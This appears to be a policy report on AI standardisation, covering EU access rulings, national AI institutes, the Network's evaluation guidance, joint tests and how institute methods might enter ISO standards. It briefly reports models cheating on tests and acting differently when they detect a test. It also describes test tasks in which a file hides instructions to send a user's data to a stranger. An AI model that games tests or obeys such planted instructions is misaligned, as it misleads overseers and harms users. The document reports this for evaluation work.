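The complaint about paywalls has had more success in court. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release several harmonised standards free of charge, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. Their lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset" of the European system (Euronews, *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, 2024). CEN and CENELEC replied that the ruling left their copyright intact.

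A second case, in April 2026, was about cigarettes. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and relies on ISO standards to measure them, so the choice of method can decide whether a cigarette is legal. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking by young people argued that cigarettes on sale exceeded the limits. A court in Rotterdam agreed that the ISO method was flawed, because it did not take enough account of smokers covering part of the filter.

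According to its press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must have general, effective, free and non-discriminatory access to standards like these, and that the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards, so it was still bound by them and could not insist on a different way of measuring.

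CEN and CENELEC welcomed this judgment too, stressing in *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) that the Court did not rule on whether copyright exists. National standards bodies have set up platforms where people can consult standards, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*. ISO and IEC, however, sued the Commission in December 2024 to overturn its decision to release some of their standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025).

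Much of the resistance to free access is financial. The standards bodies fund part of their work by selling documents, as *Is it really all about the money* points out, and free access could reduce that income. The ruling that the EU should bear the cost suggests a solution, although it does not set an amount. On the Commission's own reasoning, the AI standard EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited, so the public now has a strong claim to read it free of charge. The drafts of the other AI standards, which people could still influence, remain confidential except during the public enquiry.

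The EU may soon revise its regulation on standardisation. A Commission official told a hearing in March 2026 that the revision should speed up the work, widen participation and implement the Court's rulings on access (EESC, 2026). The Commission planned to present its proposal at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*.

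### Trade rules and US state laws

International standards can also gain legal weight through trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002, Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish even though an international food standard allowed the name for others with a suitable description.

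Another country could try a similar argument about ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would probably reply that the standard is inappropriate because it was not designed to provide the level of protection the AI Act requires, which is why the Commission rejected it. The argument could also fail because the agreement covers goods, and much AI reaches its users as an online service. The agreement deals with product characteristics and production methods, so a standard for managing an organisation may fall outside it. The rule gives governments a reason to start from ISO and IEC texts but does not guarantee that they will adopt them.

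Some US states take a more direct approach and offer a legal defence to companies that follow a framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 plausibly qualifies as such a framework, but the law does not name it. Colorado's 2024 AI law named both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a defence. The state then postponed the law from February to June 2026 while legislators debated changes, so a company should check the current text before relying on that defence.

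These credits differ from the EU's presumption because Texas did not commission the frameworks or check whether they match its law, and a company can invoke the defence only after something has gone wrong. Someone who objects to a weak framework also cannot appeal to a review like the Commission's.

California's law on frontier AI, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their approach to catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to conform to any particular standard. That probably helps explain why OpenAI calls its framework only "informed by" ISO 42001.

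## What national AI institutes measure, and how

California's law requires large developers to explain how they use standards, but the explanation doesn't show what their models can do. National AI institutes try to find that out by testing the models, and they publish advice on how to test. None of them has an automatic right to write ISO standards, because ISO develops those through national standards bodies.

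### Four institutes and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests models that companies have not yet released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. A developer could stop cooperating after an embarrassing result, or hold back the model that most needs testing.

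Britain may gain statutory powers to access AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of such powers as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach. A month earlier, the government had proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

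The institute belonged to the science and technology department when the Network changed its name in December 2025, but the government has since reorganised its departments. The Cabinet Office's October press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), names the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre as joint issuers.

CAISI, once the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, which may mean that it is no longer part of NIST. It also says that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version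 of the same story, adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Network's guidance shows that other countries have relied on that research.

American developers share their models voluntarily too. The president issued an order asking them to give the government previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

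Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. Singapore's grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and works closely with IMDA, the agency behind the country's testing guides. Neither institute is a regulator. In the joint tests described below, they mostly used models that anyone can download or pay to use online. This required no special permission, but it meant the models were already available to the public when they were tested.

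| Institute | Place in government | Access to models | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Central government | Developers share unreleased models voluntarily | None, unless Parliament passes the new clause |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department | Developers share unreleased models voluntarily | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Public agency for information technology | Publicly available models in the joint tests | None |
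| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre working with a government agency | Publicly available models in the joint tests | None |

The EU's AI Office, which works alongside these institutes, is the exception because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

### The Network and its change of name

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched at a meeting in San Francisco. Its members are institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, along with the European Commission, representing the EU. Jackson (2024) reported more than $11 million in new funding for research into AI-generated content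 in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it commits members to little.

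In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the Network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI.

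A more sceptical reading is that governments no longer liked the word "safety". Britain had already replaced it with "security" in its institute's name, and the US had removed it from its own. The 2024 mission statement included a promise to help society understand the risks of advanced AI and to minimise harm. The 2025 press release covers trust, adoption and jobs, and "safety" appears only in the old name.

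Two members of the Network, Singapore and South Korea, later tested whether AI agents leak private data, which is plainly a safety question. But the Network's first guidance document is mainly about measuring what models can do, and it leaves out the interpretation of results, which the mission statement had named as an area for joint work. Measurement is also easier for ten governments to agree on, because they can settle how to calculate a score without settling how much risk is acceptable.

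In February 2026 the members published the points on which they agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it;
- report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
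- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the headline findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make the tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few people who test AI would object to any of these. The listed open questions are harder, and include how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, and how much to publish about a test for dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members later offered. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision.

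### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first guidance, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for governments or businesses. It goes step by step through automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers, often with the help of another language model.

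Suppose the CV-screening company hires an evaluator to help it choose between two language models.

*Objective.* The evaluator first asks what decision the results will inform. In the Network's hiring example, the company chooses recall, the share of suitable applicants that the software finds, because it is afraid of missing good candidates. A company that wants to avoid interviewing unsuitable people should care more about precision, the share of selected applicants who are suitable.

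The *construct* is the ability that the test should measure. "Good at recruitment" is too vague, so the evaluator defines it as finding in a CV every qualification listed in the job description. This definition does not cover judging character, and the evaluator records that as an exclusion. If the ability has parts, such as reading dates and recognising foreign degrees, the evaluator should measure them separately.

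*Choice of test.* The guidance assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. They should read some of the questions, write down what each test really measures, and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard. A test on which all the leading models score 98% doesn't help anyone choose between them. Another problem is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions during training. The evaluator finds a suitable test with 1,000 items.

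The protocol fixes how the evaluator will put the questions and score the answers. The evaluator must score both models by the same rules, but doesn't always need to use the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for the other. If the company wants to know the best each model can do, the evaluator should find a good prompt for each. The conditions should also resemble real use as closely as the evaluator's budget allows.

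*Capability elicitation* means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Without it, a test may underestimate the model. But an evaluator who keeps improving a prompt on the same items that produce the final score will overestimate the model. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the items into three sets. Our evaluator uses 5 items for a first look, 795 for tuning and 200 for the final score, and does not look at the last 200 until the tuning is over.

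Evaluators start with small trial runs to find faults without the expense of a full run. They keep the full logs, including every question and answer, and record the model version, the company that hosts it and all the settings. The host matters because nominally the same model may have different abilities on different hosts. If a language model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores.

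An unexpected score may come from a fault in the test. Models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The service hosting the model may also be running a degraded copy. To debug an evaluation, the evaluator should read transcripts, especially of failures, and compare early results with published ones.

### What the Network took from NIST, and what it left out

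Much of this protocol builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated evaluations of language models. The protocol's three aims (comparability, realism and cost control) come from that guide, and the Network repeatedly refers readers to it for details, such as how to write evaluation code. An evaluator will therefore need the NIST guide as well, just as users of ISO/IEC 23894 need ISO 31000. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". It also adds advice for third-party evaluators and draws on the work of its other members. The three-way split comes from the UK institute, and some of the advice on scoring comes from a testing guide by Singapore's IMDA.

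The list of exclusions is long. The guidance does not cover:

- building new evaluations;
- interpreting results;
- safeguard testing or "red-teaming", in which testers try to get round a model's protections;
- AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps;
- assessments that need experts in a field to judge professional-level work;
- propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
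- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something;
- open-world evaluations, a new field.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats most of these exclusions in a one-page summary. This is useful because a reader could easily assume that "best practice" covers AI testing in general.

The Network's first document leaves out much of what matters for severe risks, though new evaluators will probably begin with the automated tests it covers. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological threats depends on how much a model helps novices, which an uplift study would measure. A developer that followed the Network's advice perfectly would know how its model scored on biology questions, but would have no agreed way to decide whether the score was alarming. The Network plans to cover agents next.

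### When two scores really differ

Suppose the evaluator's final test gives a model 60%, or 120 correct answers out of 200. A different set of 200 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 percentage points*

A score of 60% on 200 questions is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 53% to 67%. If a second institute tests the same model on 200 other questions and gets 65%, the two results may be consistent. The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 9.5 points, larger than for either score alone, and the gap is only 5 points. Each institute would need more than 700 questions before a 5-point gap could be distinguished from chance.

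The institutes can compare their results more precisely if they use the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Suppose their results differ on only 18 of the 200 questions, with the second institute alone recording a correct answer on 14 and the first alone on 4. The totals are still 60% and 65%, but the margin of error for the difference falls to about 4 points, so the gap now probably reflects something in how they ran the test. Institutes therefore have a good reason to keep full logs, because they cannot make this comparison from totals alone.

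The formula accounts only for chance. It does not cover the effects of an institute's testing choices, such as cutting off the model's answers too early or giving it a clumsy prompt, which often mattered more than chance in the joint tests.

### Same model, different scores

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, and two members have since run one of their own. The exercises were mainly meant to find out how to test, and the scores were secondary.

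#### Three institutes and a maths test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores they obtained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

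| Institute | Maths | Reading | How it prompted the model on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning step by step |

The maths scores first differed by more than 6 points, although Singapore and the US had given the model the same worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once they had aligned these, evidently because the model had been solving problems for which it got no credit.

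The reading scores, by contrast, differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The American institute had spent more time on its prompt and let the model reason before answering, and the model scored over 9 points more than in the British test. Chance can't explain a gap of that size on a test with thousands of questions. Both scores are correct, but the British one shows roughly what a user who gives simple instructions would get, and the American one shows what a skilled user could get. A government that saw only the two numbers might wrongly conclude that one of the institutes was incompetent.

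#### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise tested whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and people from the institutes then judged the answers.

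*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The more useful finding is that the language model serving as an automatic judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often a model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the automatic judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample needed. The automatic judge passed the answer, but the human judge failed it.

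People's judgements also depend on where they live. Canada's team found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, made no sense under Canadian law because the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in this exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to most other members, since only Japan and Australia ran their own tests, in Japanese and Mandarin. Countries that only label answers learn something about a model, but they can't find the kind of fault that the three institutes found in the maths test.

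#### Agents

The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. The US did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the cybersecurity tests used American code. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. An agent might be told to submit an application under a false identity, and it passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks the request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger.

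*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports low average pass rates, about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. Some failures were technical rather than dangerous, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete an innocent task. With 156 tasks per language and a single run, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the exercise could not reliably rank the languages. The automatic judges were also less reliable than when judging ordinary conversations. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

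The UK led the cybersecurity strand, in which institutes changed one setting at a time. They used two sets of hacking puzzles, with 40 and 79 tasks, and gave the agents ten attempts at each task. The choice of puzzle set affected the results by far the most. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing single tools had a significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process hardly helped, because the agent that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating itself. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance and did not change the other's.

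This seems to contradict the first exercise, where small choices changed the scores a lot. One likely reason is that the institutes first ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups, including scoring, matched. Another may be that the puzzles were very different from a reading test. An institute can't assume that a setting that had little effect on scores in one test will have little effect in the next.

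#### Two pipelines built on purpose

The AI institutes of Singapore and South Korea took the opposite approach in 2026. They agreed on 12 office tasks, three models, the scoring criteria and the automatic judge, and then each built its own software to run the tests (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The tests included no attacker. In one task, an agent for an online shop had to tell an insistent customer where a late laptop was without revealing suppliers' names or what they charged. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models followed the delivery procedure correctly but broke at least one confidentiality rule.

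The institutes' results differed most clearly for a model that the researchers call Model B. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the model was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs (58%) with Singapore's software and 21 of 60 (35%) with South Korea's. The margin of error for the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the 23-point gap is probably not due to chance. On the six tasks that South Korea designed, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A met the most in South Korea's.

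Baek and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but several differences between the set-ups may have contributed. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and a simulated user, while in South Korea's the agent had to decide to ask the user a question. Some tools were simulated in one set-up and live services in the other. The institutes also set different limits on run length, and Singapore excluded 17 runs of the Korean tasks that hit its limit. If those were mostly hard cases, excluding them would have raised its scores.

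One result barely changed with the software. On Singapore's tasks, Model B followed every safety rule in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's. Agreement between two independent set-ups is much better evidence than running one set-up twice, because a software fault would have to occur in both to produce the same wrong result. A buyer could put some trust in that finding and much less in the ranking for correctness. Mutual recognition, where one institute accepts another's results without repeating the tests, is a separate question.

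### Testing a model and auditing an organisation

An institute's evaluation and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit assess different things, use different evidence and go out of date at different speeds. Both can end in a favourable report about the same company, and buyers may treat them as interchangeable.

| | Model evaluation | Management audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model, with particular settings | An organisation's way of managing its AI |
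| Typical question | How often does the agent reveal confidential data? | Does the company assess that risk and act on the result? |
| Evidence | Test questions, answers, logs and scores | Policies, records, interviews and a sample of past decisions |
| Who supplies it | Whoever can run the model | The organisation, which has to open its files |
| Shelf life | Until the model, its host or its settings change | Normally three years, with yearly checks |

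The CV-screening company, whose supplier changed the model in May, shows why the last row matters. The change made any evaluation of the old model out of date. A certificate for the company's management system would still have been valid, and reasonably so, because the system is meant to ensure that staff test the new model. An auditor could find from the records that staff had not tested it, which an institute testing the model could not have known. Only a test could show that the software had become less fair to people with career breaks.

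A company can do well in an audit of its AI management even if the model it uses does badly in evaluations, and the opposite can also happen. For example, a careful company may license a model that leaks data. A careless company may happen to choose the safest model on the market, but an update could make that model less safe. Auditors can use evaluation results as evidence if they check which version of the model was tested. Audit evidence is of little use for evaluating a model, since a well-kept risk register doesn't show what the model will do when a customer keeps asking for the supplier's prices.

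## How the institutes' methods can become standards

A committee could turn parts of the Network's guidance on automated evaluations into a standard. Pre-standardisation is the stage before a committee takes over, when an agency publishes a method, other people try it out and the agency corrects it.

The institutes' joint maths test illustrates why this stage is useful. Singapore and the US first got different scores because their software extracted the answers differently and cut them off at different lengths. If a standard had already fixed the questions and prompts but left out these two details, both institutes could have followed it exactly and still got different scores. An agency can add a missing detail to its own guidance fairly quickly, while a change to a published ISO standard needs another ballot.

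NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, sorts topics by how ready they are. Testing methods and metrics are in the top group, which NIST considers both urgent and ready. Datasets for testing need more scientific work first, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, is in the group that needs the most groundwork. CAISI sounds less confident about testing. Its announcement of NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

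The newest guidance at this stage covers uplift (how much AI helps people do something), which the Network's document left out. CAISI released a draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US president's preferred term for AI. The announcement appeared on NIST's website under the name "NIST CAISSI", so the renamed center is evidently still part of NIST.

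### Four routes to an ISO text

An institute has no vote in SC 42, so its methods have to get into an ISO text in some other way.

| Route | How it works | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The national standards body sends an institute's staff to a working group | NIST staff contribute to more than a dozen SC 42 projects |
| Formal liaison | An outside organisation attends and comments but cannot vote | No clear case |
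| Submitted draft | A national body proposes a text that builds on an agency's work | Singapore's testing standard; NIST's "zero drafts" are heading this way |
| Citation | A standard refers to guidance that stays outside it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

*Experts.* NIST's contributions include guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001 and two documents on red-teaming. A NIST expert also edits a draft on the format of AI incident reports. But this work belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not to CAISI, which concentrates on security testing and agreements with developers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted that the institutes had had little involvement in SC 42's work. It suggested that they advise their national standards bodies and seek nominations for their own staff. The Korean institute's talk in Singapore in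 April 2026 was a point of contact, but it did not involve drafting standards.

A single national institute would probably not qualify for the fullest form of liaison, because that requires members across a broad region. The Network has such members, but it would have to show that a group of government bodies counts as an eligible organisation.

Singapore has gone furthest in submitting draft standards. It proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a testing standard that comes partly from IMDA, the agency that works with Singapore's institute.

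A standard can cite an institute's guidance. This is quick, and the agency that wrote the guidance can update it without an international vote, so the text the committee cited may change. The committee can cite a dated version instead, but then users don't get the updates. NIST reports that some standards explicitly refer to its risk framework, which predates the US institute. There is no clear case of an ISO/IEC standard citing an institute's own evaluation guidance, most of which is less than a year old. No institute seems to have given SC 42 a finished text to publish as a Publicly Available Specification.

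### NIST's zero drafts

A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST prepares before asking a standards body to start a project. NIST announced a pilot of this approach in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, and then writes and revises a full draft. People can comment by email or at listening sessions without joining a committee. NIST offered four topics and chose two, documentation and testing.

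*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for what a developer should publish about a dataset or model. The draft came out in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The templates contain requirements, so an outsider can check a document against them. The wording already follows the ISO/IEC rules for "shall" and "should". The draft also covers trade-offs. Publishing detailed evaluation results, for instance, helps customers decide whether a model suits them but may also help attackers.

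The draft leaves out complete AI systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. It defines a model as only the architecture and parameters, which excludes a filter that checks the model's answers. The supplier of the CV-screening company's language model could therefore publish a document that fully conforms but omits its filters, and that document wouldn't cover the company's own prompts and scoring rules either. This is a big gap, since Singapore and South Korea found that the software around a model can change its results considerably. NIST's reason for leaving systems out is still reasonable, because it found little published work on documenting them.

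The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. It will set out a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements and objectives, and will not focus on specific testing methods.

NIST plans to send both texts to INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee for SC 42. That committee then has to propose each text as a project, and SC 42 has to accept it. After that, NIST will be "just one voice among many", as Amironesei and Dunietz put it, and other countries can rewrite the texts.

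It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. ISO/IEC 42001 took a year of preliminary work and 38 months of formal work. At that pace, a documentation standard begun without a zero draft in March 2025, when NIST announced the pilot, would be ready in May 2029. If NIST submits its documentation text in January 2027, SC 42 would have to finish it in 28 months to match that date, ten fewer than the formal work on ISO/IEC 42001 took. A thorough first draft might make that possible, but much of the time on ISO/IEC 42001 was spent on negotiation, which other countries will still want. The pilot could be worthwhile even if it saves no time, because it lets more people comment while the text is easy to change.

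### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, has three parts:

- NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines that industry-led standards can draw on.
- NIST and the National Science Foundation support open protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different companies work together.
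- NIST researches how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations for them.

Identity is one problem that needs a shared solution. Suppose the CV-screening company adds an agent that books interviews in recruiters' calendars. The calendar service has to verify which recruiter the agent is acting for, and that the agent may add appointments but not read private ones. If every calendar company invents its own check, the agent needs a different method for each.

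NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. In late October it was still publishing blog posts on the subject, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This is normal progress for pre-standardisation, but still a long way from an international standard. Some of the results may never go to ISO. NIST notes that technical protocols sometimes develop outside the formal standards bodies, and companies may adopt one that works without waiting for a vote.

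### The argument for a larger role

The argument for giving the institutes more influence over standards has five premises:

1. Safety standards for the most capable models need expertise in measurement.
2. Standards committees lack that expertise.
3. The institutes have it.
4. They can agree on methods fast enough.
5. Countries that did not write the result will accept it.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* presents much of this argument and compares three groups that could do the work. The first is the institutes, or similar bodies, of the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul declaration in May 2024. The second is the US and China, possibly with the other signatories. The third is SC 42, with the institutes as advisers.

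| Who writes the standard | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The paper recommends using all three options, and suggests that the Seoul group could submit its texts to SC 42 afterwards. The Network is now close to the first option, but it publishes its texts as guidance rather than as standards. The second option would need strong political backing, and there is little sign of it. Interpretability, the subject suggested for SC 42, is an odd choice because NIST ranks it among the topics least ready for standardisation.

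The premise that measurement expertise is necessary is clearly true of a standard for testing whether a model helps novices make a weapon. It is less true of a standard on incident response, which mostly needs people who have handled emergencies. Measurement also cannot settle how much help to a novice is too much. The premise therefore supports a role for the institutes in writing test methods, but not a special claim to set safety thresholds, the subject the paper suggests for them.

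The paper argues that committees lack expertise because SC 42's members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. But these organisations send specialists, more than 800 of them in 2025, and OpenAI says that it takes part in SC 42. The committees therefore have some of the knowledge already, though part of it comes from companies whose products the standards will cover. A better premise is that committees have too few people who have tested the most capable models and don't work for their developers. This also fits the paper's concern about industry capture.

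The premise that the institutes have the expertise and resources for standards work holds well for the British institute and less well for most of the others. OpenAI credits testing by the American and British institutes with improvements to its systems. But CAISI, the American institute, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. According to the paper, most institutes would probably need a wider mandate and more staff to work on standards.

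The institutes can probably agree on guidance fast enough to keep it up to date, but a full international standard is realistic only for the parts of testing that change slowly, such as what an evaluator must record. The Network published a list of agreed practices 15 months after its launch and its first guidance document at 20 months, though both cover only automated evaluations. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months. If the Network's guidance then went through SC 42, the time spent there would be added to the 20 months.

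*Other countries will accept it.* The paper describes a hoped-for "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards because they respect the institutes. That may happen, but SC 42's voting rules are a firmer test. The Network's members are nine countries and the EU, which has no vote of its own. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on a new project, it would need 33 votes in favour. The nine countries would have to persuade 24 other members, so acceptance depends on what those members think of the text.

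### Objections to a standards role

#### The methods are too unsettled

In a list of open questions, NIST warns that claims about what an AI system can do often don't match what the test measured. A high score on maths problems, for example, does not show that a model can reason mathematically in general. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A standard that adopted a poor test could do harm, because buyers would trust the result and developers would have a reason to improve the score without making the model safer.

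The best reply is to standardise reporting first. An evaluator can state which system it tested, which tools the model had and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, even if experts disagree about what the score means. OpenAI asks for these details in its advice on third-party evaluations, as does the Network in much of its guidance, so agreement should be possible. But standardised reporting does not help a regulator that needs to know whether a particular score indicates danger.

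#### China and most other countries are outside the Network

Other countries could see a finished text from ten governments, most of them rich and friendly with the US, as a decision already made. Sending the text through SC 42 partly addresses this, because China has the same vote as the US there and can comment on every clause. American and Chinese experts already work on some of the same texts. For example, NIST contributes to ISO/IEC 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks, and the project's proposed leader had an Alibaba address.

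To turn their methods into international standards, the institutes would have to accept changes. Other countries might weaken the clauses the institutes care about most, or vote the text down. In its slides, NIST encourages Americans to help "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work", and other countries can form coalitions against an American proposal.

#### Institutes serve national interests

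NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), its February statement on the Network, says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" and that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists CAISI's priorities, which include shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". Critics fear that the request for CAISI's officials to report informally to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings.

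Defenders can reply that national bodies have always brought national interests to ISO, and that anyone can check a published method by running it. If a Japanese evaluator follows an American procedure and gets the same result, CAISI's motives matter much less. This is a good answer as long as the institutes publish their work. CAISI still publishes draft guidance, so other countries can read its methods, but it has stopped releasing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, so they can no longer see the results when it applies those methods. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

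#### Institutes depend on developers for access

The British and American institutes see unreleased models only with the companies' consent, so an institute might worry that proposing a demanding test would lose it access to the next model. The Institute for Security and Technology has a related concern about OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a US law, under which CAISI would develop the missing methods "in conjunction with the firms being measured".

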